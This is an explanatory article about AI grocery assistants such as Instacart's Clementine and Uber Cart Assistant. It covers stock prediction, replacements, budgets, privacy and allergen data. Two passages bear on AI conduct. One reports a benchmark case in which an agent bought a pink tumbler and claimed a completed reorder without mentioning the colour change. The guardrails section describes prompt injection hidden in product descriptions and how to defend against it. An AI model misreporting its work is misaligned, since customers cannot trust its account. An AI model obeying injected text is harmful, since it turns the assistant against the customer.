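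In February 2026, Instacart launched the Preference Picker, which lets customers choose bananas that are "Not Ripe", "Almost Ripe" or "Ripe". Instacart started with bananas because they are its best-selling product and customers had written shoppers more than 32 million notes about them. It planned to explore similar choices for the ripeness of avocados and the thickness of deli meat. Axios' *Uber Eats rolls out AI assistant for grocery shopping* (2026) mentioned the Preference Picker as an example of grocery platforms competing to make ordering easier.

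Customers use the Preference Picker to tell the shopper which bananas to take from the shelf, which can't be determined in advance from order history or a catalog. It doesn't change which product goes into the cart. Instacart groups it with other tools for guiding shoppers under the name Grocery Quality Controls. The company hasn't said whether Clementine can fill in the preference when a customer asks for something like bananas for tonight's banana bread.

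### When preferences and history conflict

Suppose the household from the earlier example becomes vegan and switches to oat milk. Cow's milk was in 18 of its first 20 orders, so if the software only counts past orders, oat milk won't overtake it until the 19th order after the change, more than four months later. Counting only the last 30 days, one of the measures Cao and colleagues used, would put oat milk ahead after three weekly orders. But a 30-day count would drop the detergent before it was due again, because the household buys it every 35 days.

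When a customer becomes vegan, a ranking based on past orders will still suggest cow's milk for their next order, however quickly it adapts. The customer can avoid this by setting "vegan" as a stated preference before placing that order.

When a vegan guest stays for the weekend, it would be better for the customer to mention the guest in the conversation and ask Clementine to apply the restriction to that order alone. If the customer changes the saved preference instead, Clementine may keep suggesting vegan food after the guest has left. The guest's oat milk will still enter the order history, but one carton in 21 orders barely affects a simple count.

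Past orders are harder to interpret when several people share an account. Under Instacart's family account terms, all future carts are shared, and any member can add items, remove them or place the order. One member may be vegetarian while another orders bacon every week, so their combined history wouldn't reflect either person's preferences. The family terms don't specify whether Clementine combines members' histories or preferences, but they make the person who places the order solely responsible for checking it. Instacart's general terms, quoted in ConductAtlas' *AI Output Accuracy Disclaimer* (2026), similarly make customers responsible for how they use AI output.

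Instacart hasn't published how Clementine prioritizes today's request, saved preferences, and past orders. A reasonable rule would be to rank them in that order, with an exception for allergies. If a customer with a nut-free setting asks for "my usual granola" and that granola contains almonds, the assistant should point out the conflict before adding it, because the setting may protect someone else in the household.

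### What Instacart may do with the data

Instacart's *Privacy Policy* (2026) dates from January, eight months before Clementine's launch. It was still in place on 21 October, according to *instacart privacy policy*, an archive record from ConductAtlas, a service that monitors companies' terms. The policy allows Instacart to use personal information, including order history and interactions with chatbots, to personalize its service, show advertising, study how people shop, and test and improve features. The help page for the assistant's earlier version stated more specifically that Instacart may use conversations to improve its AI features. It also told customers never to share sensitive health information with the assistant, even though the product offers to plan meals around dietary needs.

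Instacart's policy lists the kinds of data that the company may have sold or shared with advertising and marketing partners, including purchase history, interactions with chatbots, and inferences about a customer's preferences from past orders. Under this policy, Instacart could infer from someone's groceries that they are probably vegan and share that guess with advertisers.

The same table lists chat transcripts and customers' uploaded files in a separate category, with no such recipients. This suggests that Instacart doesn't sell the text of conversations, although it may share information about how people use its chatbots. The policy doesn't explain how it distinguishes the two. It also lets Instacart use outside software that records clicks and keystrokes, and lists those recordings with the data that may go to advertising partners.

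Instacart may also give any category of personal information to suppliers that help run its service, which would presumably include an outside provider of language models. It sends order details to the retailer that fills the order. Customers can also opt in to sharing their names, contact details and orders with retailers for marketing, according to an undated Instacart help page. When Instacart runs a retailer's own site, the retailer may receive information from customers' interactions there, so a conversation with Instacart Cart Assistant could be less private than one with Clementine. If another company buys Instacart, as DoorDash has offered to do, customers' information may go to the new owner.

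Instacart's rights to use photographed shopping lists are less clear. In April 2026, its terms of service gave it a perpetual license to train machine-learning systems on content customers uploaded, according to ConductAtlas' *AI Training Content License*. Instacart rewrote the terms in May and may have removed the clause.

Depending on the laws where they live, customers can ask Instacart for a copy of their data, correct it, have it deleted, or opt out of its sale and its use for targeted advertising. Where the law requires it, Instacart honors Global Privacy Control, a browser setting that sends the opt-out automatically, but it ignores the older "Do Not Track" signal. Instacart sets no fixed time limit for keeping personal information and says it keeps it for as long as needed.

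The policy doesn't list a way to keep an old order out of future suggestions, or to use the assistant without letting Instacart learn from the conversation. A customer who wants Clementine to stop suggesting food for last year's diet can change a saved preference, but for the past orders, the policy offers only a request to correct or delete personal data.

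## Estimating what is on the shelf

The lunch plan has six items, from sandwich bread to crackers, and each must be matched to a product that the chosen store has. Instacart can't look at most of the shelves, so its software estimates what is on them. It gives every item an availability score, the estimated probability, from 0 to 1, that a shopper will find the item in the store.

### How much Instacart observes

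Instacart advertises Clementine's information about what is on the shelves as "real time". But *How Instacart Uses Machine Learning to Suggest Replacements for Out-of-Stock Products* (Machine Learning Times, 2026), a post by Instacart's engineers, lists "predicting product availability without real-time inventory data" as one of their main problems.

The launch figures support the engineers, since they work out to only about one signal a day for every 200 items. Danker writes in *Introducing Store View and Second Store Check* that shoppers produce this data as they pick products, report gaps and make substitutions. Instacart handled about 930,000 orders a day in 2025. At ten products per order, the average in its 2017 dataset, shoppers would look for about 9 million products a day, which fits the volume of signals. So a signal is probably one shopper finding, or failing to find, one item.

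At that rate, shoppers could check at most one item in 200 in a day, and the actual share is lower because many signals concern the same items. Rogers said on Instacart's *Q2 2026 Maplebear Inc Earnings Call* (2026) that shoppers visit large stores more than 15 times a day on average (Maplebear is the company's legal name). If ten of those visits include bananas, ten of the store's signals are about bananas, while a jar of cardamom may go unchecked for months.

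Retailers' stock records are often wrong. *Inventory record inaccuracy in grocery retailing* (2025) cites a study of 37 stores of a major American retailer, in which DeHoratius and Raman found errors in 65% of the records. The average error was five units per product, or 35% of the average number on the shelf. Many such errors don't affect an order, because the shopper can still find yogurt if the record shows 12 and the shelf holds 7. But if the record shows 5 and the shelf is empty, a customer can order yogurt that isn't there.

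### The three-part model

Instacart published its method for estimating availability in 2023, though its models may have changed since. Adams has said that Clementine relies on the company's availability models. The previous model recalculated scores every two to four hours, which was expensive, and it used signals that were already several hours old. Engineers also found it hard to tell why it was wrong about an item. They replaced it with a model in three parts: general, trending and real-time.

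The general score is the item's usual found rate. For organic bananas, a single store provides enough observations in a week to calculate it. For rarely bought products, the software adds data from longer periods, larger areas and similar products until it has a minimum number of observations, called K. At the extreme, it uses 180 days of data from the whole country.

Suppose K is 50 (Instacart hasn't published the real value). Shoppers looked for the yogurt in the lunch plan only 12 times last week in the chosen store, so the software uses the past month's data from nearby stores instead. Shoppers there looked for the yogurt 60 times and found it 51 times, which gives a general score of 51/60, or 0.85.

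The choice of K is a compromise. With only 12 observations, one more empty shelf could move the score by about 8 percentage points. A larger sample is steadier but less relevant, and a national average won't reflect a problem in one store.

The trending part adjusts for recent events, such as a run on paper towels, a shortage of baby formula or a sports final. It is an XGBoost model, the same kind of decision-tree program that Cao and colleagues used to rank past purchases. Its most important input is the general score, and it also uses what shoppers have found over periods from the past half day to the past 30 days. If it produces 0.70 for the yogurt, the engineers can compare that with the general score of 0.85 and trace the drop to something recent.

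The real-time part starts with the latest report on the item, from a shopper or the retailer, and how long ago it came in. If a shopper has just found the shelf empty, the software uses past data on how long restocking usually takes. Suppose a shopper finds no yogurt at 2 p.m., and the store has previously restocked it within three hours 20% of the time and by the next morning 90% of the time. For an order that a shopper will pick at 5 p.m., the chance of finding yogurt is then closer to 20% than to the usual 85%. The model combines these restocking figures with other inputs, including the retailer's stock level and older history.

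### How often the scores change

A single report loses its value as the hours pass. The engineers therefore limited real-time scoring to items with a report from the past 10 hours, which was only about 1% of the total. They set the schedule for the rest by how recently each item had a signal:

| Items | Latest signal | Share of items | General score | Trending score | Real-time update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
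| Frequent | Within 10 hours | About 1% | Daily | Hourly | Yes |
| Middle | Within a month | About 85% | Daily | Daily | No |
| Rare | Longer ago | The rest | Daily | Daily | No |

This cut computing costs by about 80%, and Instacart reports that it also gave better results in a live test. *Lessons Learned*, Shu and Khanna's account of Instacart's move to real-time machine learning, says that availability scores now update in seconds instead of a couple of hours. If the 2023 schedule still applies, the faster updates matter only for the 1%.

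In a store with 20,000 items, the 1% would be about 200. These are the items customers order most, so they make up much more than 1% of a typical cart. In the lunch plan, they may well include the apples and the bread, but probably not the nut-free crackers.

The 85% is harder to explain. The engineers wrote that the catalog was hundreds of times larger than the number of daily signals from shoppers. Even if every signal concerned a different item, shoppers could have checked less than a third of the catalog in a month. Presumably, a retailer's stock report also counts as a signal. If so, "seen within a month" often means that the item appeared in the retailer's computer records, which contain errors.

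New scores also have to reach the search software. In *Instacart's Item Availability Architecture*, Prescott, one of the engineers, explains that the software reads scores from a database because getting a score from the model for every item would take too long. The company copies new scores into this database several times a day. Between copies, when an item with an outdated score appears in a customer's search results, the software requests a new score in the background, so that customer may still see results based on the old one. This method roughly matches updates to demand, and it cut the work of loading scores by two thirds. However, items hidden from the results can't trigger an update, so their scores stay the same until the next full copy.

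### New sources of data since 2023

The catalog has grown from hundreds of millions of items in 2023 to more than 2 billion, so observations are probably at least as scarce now as they were then. Instacart has tried to get more of them from retailers and cameras.

In 2023, the model already used stock levels from some retailers, and Instacart was exploring closer technical links with Publix, a supermarket chain. By 2025, Danker was citing "deep integrations with retailers' inventory systems", but he didn't say how many retailers take part or how often they send updates.

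Instacart announced its camera project, Store View, in March 2025 (The Shelby Report, 2025). It offers shoppers extra work filming store shelves, one aisle at a time, and software identifies which products are there and which are missing. The company planned to expand Store View across the United States and Canada during 2025, but in July 2026 it still described the project as a pilot with retailers such as Sprouts. That month, Instacart bought Arpalus, whose software recognizes products in shelf videos with more than 95% accuracy on average (Instacart, 2026). At exactly 95% accuracy, the software would misidentify about 1,000 items in one pass through a store with 20,000.

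Instacart also makes Caper Carts, in-store shopping carts with a screen, a scale and cameras. Each cart has five cameras, two of which face the shelves, according to NVIDIA, which supplies the carts' processors. The carts are in use in more than 100 cities, but they may still be in only a small share of Instacart's nearly 100,000 stores.

Video could help most with rarely ordered products. A shopper filling an order checks only the products on the list, while a video of the aisle covers everything in it, including products that nobody has ordered for weeks. A shelf that was full at 9 a.m. can be empty by 5 p.m., so Instacart would still need to predict what is in stock even if it filmed every aisle daily.

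### The chance of a complete order

Suppose Clementine has found a candidate product for each planned item in the lunch plan, with these invented scores: bread 0.98, sliced turkey 0.90, cheese 0.95, apples 0.97, yogurt 0.85 and crackers 0.96. The number of products the shopper can expect to find is the sum of the scores:

0.98 + 0.90 + 0.95 + 0.97 + 0.85 + 0.96 = 5.61

That looks reassuring, at about 5.6 out of six. The chance of finding all six is much lower. If the products are independent, meaning that the absence of one has no bearing on the others, it is the product of the scores:

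0.98 × 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.97 × 0.85 × 0.96 ≈ 0.66

So about one order in three would be missing something. That share would rise with longer lists, to about half for lists of ten products with a similar mix of scores.

The assumption of independence often fails in a grocery store. The cheese and the yogurt may arrive on the same refrigerated truck. If their absences were independent, both would be missing in 0.75% of orders (0.05 × 0.15), but if every late truck emptied both shelves, both could be missing in as many as 5%. A snowstorm or a busy Sunday can affect the whole list. Instacart says that floods in New York and shortages of baby formula and tampons increased the share of orders canceled because items were out of stock.

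Shared causes leave the expected number of available products at 5.6 but concentrate the missing ones in fewer orders. If the other five products were missing only when the yogurt was missing too, the chance of a complete order would be 85%. If no two products were ever missing together, it would be 61%. The true figure lies between these limits and is probably somewhat above 66%, with a greater risk that several products are missing at once.

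All this assumes that the scores are accurate, so that shoppers find products with a score of 0.85 about 85% of the time. During a sudden shortage, many scores will be too high at once because the model needs time to adapt. The score also estimates only the chance of finding any of the item, but the parent wants ten cups of yogurt. If the shopper finds four cups, the published model counts that as a success, even though the parent is six cups short for the lunches.

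Instacart hasn't published how well its scores match what shoppers find. On the earnings call, Rogers said the found rate and the share of complete orders had both improved year over year for the 16th quarter in a row, but he gave no figure for either. Outside figures are rare. RetailWire's *Should Online Shoppers Be Alerted to High-Stock Delivery Windows?* (2024) cites a 2018 industry study that put the out-of-stock rate in the United States at 15% for online groceries and 8.3% in physical stores. The invented lunch scores average a 6.5% risk per product, which is lower than both rates.

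### Hiding doubtful items

Instacart has to choose the lowest score at which it still offers an item. If the threshold is 0.80, the parent can order all six products. Raising it to 0.90 increases the chance of finding everything in the order to 78%, but the parent can no longer order the yogurt, which was probably on the shelf.

Instacart calls this the trade-off between selection (the number of items it displays) and found rate. A high threshold makes the store look emptier than it is, while a low one leads to more replacements and refunds. Instacart found that customers whose orders were complete were twice as likely to return as those with low found rates, and that the effect was stronger for new customers. This comparison alone doesn't prove that missing products drive people away, since customers with low found rates may also live near worse stores. Instacart also ran experiments on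 this but didn't publish their results separately.

Hiding an item also stops customers from ordering it, so shoppers no longer look for it and Instacart loses its best source of evidence that the item is back. After that, only retailer data, shelf videos or the usual restocking time can raise the score.

The right threshold varies by product, retailer and region. In Prescott's example, three models, three product categories, four retailers, two regions and eight customer groups would require 576 separate thresholds. The engineers instead set one base threshold per model and add or subtract a fixed amount for each category, retailer, region and customer group, which requires only 20 numbers. During the formula shortage, they could adjust the threshold for formula alone. They later built software that monitors found rates, orders and retention and recommends such adjustments. Because thresholds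 also vary by customer group, two customers may get different selections from the same store at the same moment.

A middle course is to show the doubtful item with a warning. Instacart added "low stock" and "many in stock" labels, and *Disclosing Low Product Availability* reports a field experiment with more than 840,000 of its customers. Customers were 25% less likely to buy an item when they could see that it was scarce. Refunds fell by 3.7% and replacements by 2.9%. Over the long term, customers who received the warnings spent 5.8% more, partly because they had fewer refunds and tried other stores. The warnings had the greatest effect on customers who were new to a store or had often missed out on products before.

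An assistant chooses the product for the customer, so a warning on the search page comes too late. Clementine could avoid low-scoring items, or show the warning when the customer reviews the cart. Instacart hasn't explained whether Clementine does either.

How an assistant handles a requested product that seems to be out of stock also matters. *iPrefBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that operate phone apps, includes a case in which an agent had to reorder a cream-colored tumbler. The agent noticed that cream might be out of stock, bought a pink one and reported that it had completed the reorder, without mentioning the color. Clementine is a different agent in a different kind of shop, but it could make the same mistake with a customer's usual yogurt. The customer would be more likely to catch it, because Clementine leaves the final purchase to them.

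### Why tomorrow's delivery needs a different score

Suppose the parent orders at 9 p.m. on Sunday for delivery on Monday morning. The yogurt shelf is empty, but the store refills it overnight. The score might be 0.10 for Sunday night and 0.90 for Monday morning, and only the Monday score matters to the parent.

Instacart's older system had a single score per item, so it would have hidden the yogurt on Sunday night. The 2023 system can return different scores for the same item depending on the purpose. Instacart needs to know what is in stock now when it decides which store to send a shopper to, but it needs a forecast for the delivery time when a customer fills a cart for later. Danker writes that the company can predict whether an item will be back when the store reopens and then check the prediction in the morning.

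Whether an item is in stock depends partly on the time of day. *How Online Retailers Can Avoid Costly Out-of-Stock Issues* (Kim, Knight and Mitrofanov, 2024) reports an experiment in which Instacart told some customers which delivery times tend to have more stock. RetailWire gives the details. The message appeared at checkout for deliveries between 10 a.m. and 3 p.m., because most stores refill their shelves overnight or early in the morning. It made customers 9.8% more likely to choose one of those times. The proportion of items replaced fell by 2.7% and the proportion refunded by 2.2%. These effects are small, but the message changed only some people's choices. Customers also took 15% longer to check out.

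If Clementine builds the cart before the customer has chosen a delivery time, it would have to assume one, perhaps the earliest available, or check the cart again once the customer has decided. Instacart hasn't described how Clementine handles this.

### When the shopper finds an empty shelf

If the yogurt is missing after all, the shopper's app recommends a replacement or a refund based on the customer's preferences, according to Instacart's *Providing a more straightforward replacements experience*. The shopper can also scan other options, and the customer can approve the shopper's choice or pick one of the other options.

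Instacart's software works out possible replacements in advance, as the company's engineers explain in the post that Machine Learning Times republished. For each product, it first collects candidates from earlier replacements, the same catalog category, the same aisle and products with similar descriptions. It then narrows these to a couple of hundred by popularity and how closely the names match. This shortlist includes more than 95% of the replacements that shoppers choose.

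A neural network then estimates the probability that customers would accept each candidate. It compares the two products' names, brands, sizes, categories and dietary labels, with differences in size and brand among the most important factors. This works reasonably well for rare products, but for common ones, the record of what customers accepted in the past is a better guide. The engineers therefore combine the two:

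final score = w × past approval + (1 − w) × predicted approval

The weight w rises from near 0 to near 1 as the number of past attempts grows. Suppose the network predicts 65% approval for the strawberry version of the yogurt, but customers have accepted it only 40% of the time. The final score would be close to 0.65 after a handful of attempts and close to 0.40 after about 400.

At first, Instacart ranked replacements the same way for every retailer. This favored national brands, which every chain sells, over each chain's own cheaper products, and customers complained about paying more for the replacement than for the original. Instacart's engineers now rank replacements separately for each retailer. This change reduced complaints and increased the share of customers' chosen replacements that were in stock.

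This published model covers customers in general, while other parts of the system handle personal tastes. On the earnings call, Rogers announced a new replacement model that takes more account of dietary preferences, making Instacart "much more likely" to suggest products such as gluten-free or allergen-free ones. Instacart could still suggest a popular replacement that is wrong for the nut-free lunches, such as a yogurt with a granola topping. It is also unclear whether the shopper would learn about the nut restriction if the parent mentioned it only to Clementine.

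Customers can reduce this risk by deciding beforehand. In its help text, Instacart lists three options for each product:

- With "best match", the shopper chooses, taking into account replacements the customer has approved before.
- With "specific item", the customer picks the replacement from suggestions or the store's catalog.
- With "refund", the customer gets the money back, though the shopper may still propose something for approval.

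Customers with an allergy are safer choosing a specific replacement or a refund than accepting the best match. They can set these instructions on the product page, in the cart, at checkout or after ordering, according to Instacart's *Replacements*, a guide for retailers. The instructions carry over to future orders. If a replacement's price differs from the original item's, the customer pays or gets back the difference.

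Danker writes that customers are happy with shoppers' replacements 95% of the time, without explaining how Instacart measures this. But the Baymard Institute, which tests website usability, found that 76% of participants had at least some difficulty with substitutions on grocery sites, partly because they had to decide product by product. It suggests asking only about products at risk of being out of stock. Clementine could use the availability scores to do this, asking the parent about the yogurt and perhaps the turkey, but not the other four items.

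When a missing item is refunded, Instacart may check for it at another branch of the same chain, a feature it calls Second Store Check. If that branch has the item and a shopper is free, Instacart creates a second delivery order, which the customer can cancel without a fee. The item keeps its original price, but coupons and discounts may not apply. Instacart excludes alcohol, prescriptions and gift orders.

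## Choosing products, quantities and a total within budget

Even with accurate availability scores, the assistant still has most of the choice to make. A supermarket may have fresh tomatoes, cherry tomatoes, canned diced tomatoes and tomato paste in stock at once, and a planned item listed only as "tomatoes" could match any of them. The assistant has to pick one, work out how many packages to buy and keep the total within the customer's limit. Uber has published how its own assistant does this, but Clementine may work differently.

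### Judging products in context

The language model that compares candidate products in Uber Cart Assistant must rate them on a fixed scale. Biyani and colleagues describe the scale as running from direct matches through reasonable variants, acceptable substitutes and adjacent products to poor matches.

The same can of tomatoes can land at either end of this scale. Uber's engineers consider canned diced tomatoes a strong candidate for a stew and fresh ones more suitable for a salad. The other entries here are illustrations:

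| Grade | Tomatoes for stew | Tomatoes for salad |
|---|---|---|
| Direct match | Canned diced tomatoes | Fresh tomatoes |
| Reasonable variant | Canned whole tomatoes | Cherry tomatoes |
| Acceptable substitute | Fresh tomatoes | Sun-dried tomatoes |
| Adjacent product | Tomato paste | Salsa |
| Poor match | Ketchup | Canned diced tomatoes |

Outside developers, whose apps can send recipes to Instacart's website, can provide much less context than a Clementine conversation does. In Instacart's *Frequently asked questions*, a developer asks how to get the right product when a search for a red tomato may return cherry tomatoes or larger ones. The answer is that developers can send only the product name, and Instacart does the matching. Instacart's *Recipe page*, a guide for the same developers, adds optional filters for brands and some diets, but the matching ignores an ingredient's preparation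 instructions. A recipe app that wants canned tomatoes therefore has to put "canned" in the product name. Clementine could choose products more accurately because it can draw on the whole conversation.

Uber's model rates only whether a product suits the purpose. Other steps deal with price and quantity, because a suitable product may still cost too much or come in an impractical size. If one score covered everything, a low score for sliced turkey could mean that it was the wrong meat, too expensive or sold only in five-pound packs, and an engineer couldn't tell which. Separate steps also help when the cart goes over budget, because the software can look for a cheaper product among those already found suitable.

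How closely a product must match the request is partly a policy choice. DoorDash's written rules for grading its assistant's carts, published by Herrera and colleagues, count a different brand or cut of meat as a mistake unless the customer allowed alternatives. Under these rules, a slice of cake can't replace a whole cake. "Organic" is a requirement if the customer asks for it, but the assistant loses no points when the store has no clearly organic version. For a recipe such as tacos, the cart needs the core ingredients but not every topping.

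### From recipe amounts to packages

A request for "12 eggs" should produce one carton of 12. Software that reads the 12 as a number of packages will order 144 eggs. The basic calculation is

packages = amount needed / amount per package, rounded up

The lunch plan calls for ten cups of yogurt, which come in packs of six, so the assistant needs to round 1.67 packs up to two. Rounding up isn't always enough. Biyani and colleagues give the example of eight water bottles, which could mean an 8-pack, a 12-pack, two 6-packs or single bottles, depending on what the store sells and how much excess is acceptable.

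The calculation works only if both amounts are in the same unit, and recipes often use cups for ingredients that stores sell by weight. A cup of flour weighs about 120 grams, so a five-pound bag holds nearly 19 cups. A cup of fresh basil leaves weighs only about 24 grams. If the software used the flour conversion for basil, it would buy five times as much basil as the recipe needs.

In Uber's design, a language model interprets the amount and the packaging, and ordinary code then does the arithmetic and checks that the store can sell that quantity. The software first looks for the package size in the product's title and description, then uses the catalog's structured fields to confirm it or fill gaps. This order makes sense for products like yogurt, where the title may include "six 4-ounce cups" while the size field contains only "24 ounces". If anything is still unclear, the software relies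 on general knowledge about groceries.

The difference between stated and estimated quantities matters when package sizes don't match the quantity needed. Suppose the store sells turkey in 7-ounce packs. If the parent had asked for a pound, the assistant would need three packs, because two contain only 14 ounces. But the pound in the lunch plan was the assistant's guess at what ten sandwiches need, so two packs would be enough. DoorDash's graders also allow some leeway, accepting common package sizes that exceed the need and failing a cart only if the amount is clearly extreme or too small.

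Instacart asks outside developers to help with the conversion. Its *Units of measurement* lists cups for rolled oats, pounds for flour and "each" for tomatoes, and suggests giving an amount in more than one unit, such as one liter or 32 fluid ounces of chicken broth. Instacart still warns developers that it can't guarantee the right quantity. For example, a request for two jars of marinara sauce might put only one in the cart. The warning is a good reason to check the quantities in any cart, though it doesn't show how often Clementine makes this mistake.

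### Ten lunches for under $40

The parent who asked for five days of nut-free lunches for two children now has a product and a quantity for each planned item. With invented prices, the first draft of the cart looks like this:

| Planned item | Package | Number | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bread | Loaf of 20 slices | 1 | $4 |
| Sliced turkey | 8-ounce pack | 2 | $12 |
| Cheese | Pack of 10 slices | 1 | $4 |
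| Apples | Bag of 10 | 1 | $7 |
| Yogurt | Pack of 6 cups | 2 | $10 |
| Crackers | Box of 10 small bags | 1 | $6 |
| **Total** | | | **$43** |

The cart is $3 over the limit. If the store has another suitable yogurt at $3 a pack instead of $5, two packs cost $6 and the total falls to $39.

Choosing the cheapest product for every planned item from the start can raise the total. Suppose the cheapest bread is a $3 loaf with 16 slices. Ten sandwiches need 20 slices, so the parent would have to buy two loaves for $6, when one $4 loaf would have been enough.

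Choosing the cheapest of everything can also make the lunches worse for no benefit. Suppose the assistant rates how well each product suits the request from 0 to 10. Switching to the cheaper yogurt lowers the rating from 9 to 8 and saves $4. Switching to a cheaper turkey that falls apart in a sandwich also saves $4, but lowers the rating from 9 to 5. Either change brings the cart under $40, so the assistant should change the yogurt and keep the better turkey. Making both changes would cut the bill to $35, an extra saving the parent didn't ask for.

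In general, the software has to choose one option for each planned item so that the total rating is as high as possible and the total price stays within the budget. Mathematicians call this a multiple-choice knapsack problem. With ten options per item, six items give a million possible carts, which a computer can check quickly, but 20 items give 10²⁰, so the software needs a method that avoids trying them all. Biyani and colleagues write that Uber handles price limits and deals with "deterministic constraint optimization", meaning code that gives the same answer every time, but they don't publish the formula.

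Deals complicate the calculation because some depend on the whole cart. If the parent has a coupon for $5 off orders of at least $40, the original $43 cart costs $38, while the $39 cart doesn't qualify and still costs $39. An assistant that looked for savings one product at a time would miss this.

*ComboShoppingBench* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI agents handle such problems. The researchers, who work at the Chinese online retailer JD.com, wrote 291 shopping tasks for a simulated store, each with a budget and five or six coupons. They built a working basket before writing each request, so every task had at least one solution, but agents could pass with any basket that met the requirements. A program recalculated the final price, including delivery fees.

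The agent with the best overall result, GPT-5.5 with extended reasoning, met the budget in 86.3% of tasks and found the best combination of coupons 94.2% of the time. Without extended reasoning, the same model's results fell to 61.9% and 39.2%. Some of the budget failures may be carts that cost too little, because some customers gave a target or a range instead of an upper limit.

With extended reasoning, GPT-5.5 passed every test in 61.2% of tasks. More of its baskets than that were usable, since an agent also had to explain the purchase well and report each price correctly to pass. The coupons were deliberately tricky, and stronger models have come out since. But a language model can plan a good lunch and still get the bill wrong, which supports Uber's choice to leave prices and totals to code.

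### What the parent actually pays

The $39 covers only the groceries. The FTC, the American consumer protection agency, alleged in a complaint that Instacart's mandatory service fees add as much as 15% to the cost of an order, even when it advertises "free delivery". A 15% fee would bring the total to $44.85 before any delivery fee, tax or tip. To keep the groceries and that fee under $40, the parent could spend at most $34.78 on groceries.

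Removing products may save less than expected, because a smaller cart can bring back the delivery fee for Instacart+ members. Instacart acknowledges that some retailers charge more on its platform than in their stores to offset the cost of same-day delivery. A budget based on last week's supermarket receipt might therefore be too small for the same food. When a store sells apples by the pound, the price also depends on the weight of the apples the shopper picks.

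A budget of "under $40" is ambiguous because some customers mean only the groceries and others mean the full amount they'll be charged. In its launch release, Instacart promises that Clementine can help people stay on budget but doesn't define what the budget includes. According to the help text for the assistant's earlier version, the prices in recommendations may leave out taxes, fees and promotions. A careful assistant would show the customer both totals or ask which one the limit applies to.

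### Preferences and strict limits

The parent would probably accept a different brand of yogurt to save $4, but if "no nuts" refers to an allergy, no saving justifies crackers with peanuts in them. The software therefore has to remove any product that violates a strict limit before it rates the rest. It can then raise or lower each product's rating for preferences, which a low price or a good match can outweigh.

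If the assistant subtracted three points from any product with nuts, peanut butter crackers rated 9 would drop to 6 and could still rank above plain crackers rated 5. Excluding products with nuts would rule out the peanut butter crackers regardless of price.

In Uber's design, the context field can mark a limit as strict, which means later steps must satisfy it. Anthropic's guide to shopping agents, by Shazal and Koen, also recommends remembering allergies between conversations so that customers don't have to repeat them.

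Under DoorDash's grading rules, according to Herrera and colleagues, an assistant loses 4 points out of 100 for missing a relevant dietary preference but fails the entire conversation for leaving out a required product. The small penalty is reasonable for someone who usually likes low-fat milk. But if a grader counted a nut allergy as an ordinary dietary preference, a cart with peanut crackers could pass when a cart with no crackers failed, even though the peanut crackers would be much worse for a child with the allergy. The rules have a separate 20 points for safety, including food safety, but an error there doesn't cause automatic failure either.

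Instacart's launch release lists "gluten-free, vegetarian, nut-free, or organic" together and says that Clementine "suggests based on how a household actually eats". This wording suits preferences better than allergies. It doesn't specify whether the nut-free setting excludes products that contain nuts or only ranks them lower, so customers with allergies shouldn't assume that it excludes these products.

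### What a label in the catalog can establish

An assistant can enforce a strict dietary limit only if it knows what is in each product. Instacart gets this information from packaging, manufacturers and other outside sources. On a help page about dietary labels, Instacart says it can't guarantee that its allergen or ingredient data is accurate or complete, and that the package in the store may list additional or different ingredients. Customers "assume all risk regarding product information".

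The same page defines the dietary labels. "Gluten free" means that the package or product description makes that claim. "Vegan" typically means that the product has no meat, fish, dairy, eggs or other animal ingredients. Instacart notes that "keto" and "paleo" have no regulatory or agreed definition. None of these labels means that Instacart has tested the food.

A missing label is even weaker evidence, because the Health Tags that Danker described covered only part of the catalog, and a suitable box of crackers may have no tag. The diet filters that Instacart offers to outside developers are organic, gluten-free, fat-free, vegan, kosher, sugar-free and low-fat, with none for nuts or any other allergen. Clementine has a nut-free setting, so it must use some other data, but Instacart hasn't published how complete that data is.

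A better rule for the lunch cart would accept plain apples without a label, reject crackers that list peanuts, and have Clementine ask the parent about crackers without clear nut information. Rejecting everything without a nut-free label would be safe but useless, because it would also exclude the apples.

The physical package is a better source for allergens than the catalog because the law regulates it. *Have Food Allergies?*, a guide from the FDA, the American food regulator, explains that most packaged foods must declare any of nine major allergens used to make them, including peanuts and tree nuts such as almonds and walnuts. Warnings about accidental traces, such as "may contain nuts", are voluntary in the United States, so a product without one may still contain traces.

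Even package labels can be wrong, and Allergy & Asthma Network's *How to Read a Food Label for Food Allergies* notes that mislabeled products often lead to recalls and that manufacturers may change ingredients without notice. Unannounced changes are a particular problem for an assistant that reorders a household's usual products, since a granola that was safe in 20 earlier orders may have a new recipe. The food allergy charity FARE found that 71% of people in the food allergy community read the label on every food every time, even if they have bought it before. FARE has urged regulators to require the same allergen information on online product pages as on packages.

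### When a replacement changes the cart

Every check so far applies to a particular product, so none covers a replacement that a shopper might pick. If the cheaper yogurt in the lunch cart runs out, a shopper might replace it with the original one at $5 a pack. That would bring the cart back to $43 and put the parent over budget again, even though the parent hadn't changed anything.

The replacement could also contain nuts, or come in packs of four and leave the parent two cups short. It needs the same checks for suitability, quantity, price and allergens as the original product. DoorDash's graders count a replacement as correct only if the customer approved it, which is a sensible minimum.

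A shopper at the shelf can read the actual package, which Clementine can't. But this helps only if the shopper knows about the allergy and takes the time to check.

### Guardrails before the cart appears

Uber places guardrails, checks that keep an AI system within set limits, throughout the process instead of only at the end, so each can stop a different kind of mistake.

Some guardrails are ordinary code that checks whether price limits hold, the quantity calculation makes sense, the products are available and eligible, and the store can combine them into a cart. Others require interpretation, so they use language models to check whether a recipe or summary matches the products in the cart and whether a message is a grocery request. If someone asks for help with a tax return, for example, the assistant should decline instead of turning the request into a shopping list.

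The assistant also has to resist prompt injection, which is text designed to make a model ignore its instructions. A customer could type such text, or someone could hide it in a product description, for example as an order to put that product in every cart. Shazal and Koen recommend cleaning and marking all text from outside parties before the model reads it. They also want the cart to accept only product codes that the store's system supplied during the conversation, so that the model can't add a product it invented.

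A useful rule for staying within a budget is to check what the cart's total would be after a change, not just the change itself. Suppose the budget is $40, the cart stands at $35, and the assistant tries to add two $4 products at the same moment. Each addition alone gives $39, so both could pass, and the cart would end up at $43. If the software makes the changes one at a time and checks the new total each time, it will stop the second.

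Guardrails can't make up for facts missing from the catalog. If a yogurt's record doesn't mention the almonds in its topping, every check can work as designed and still let the yogurt into the cart of a shopper who avoids nuts.

### Review, payment and the last check

Like Clementine, Uber Cart Assistant leaves placing the order to the customer, who can first change quantities and swap brands, as Uber's chief technology officer, Praveen Neppalli Naga, told Axios. Shazal and Koen would enforce this in the software by giving the agent no way to charge a card. The agent could only display the cart with an order button for the customer to press.

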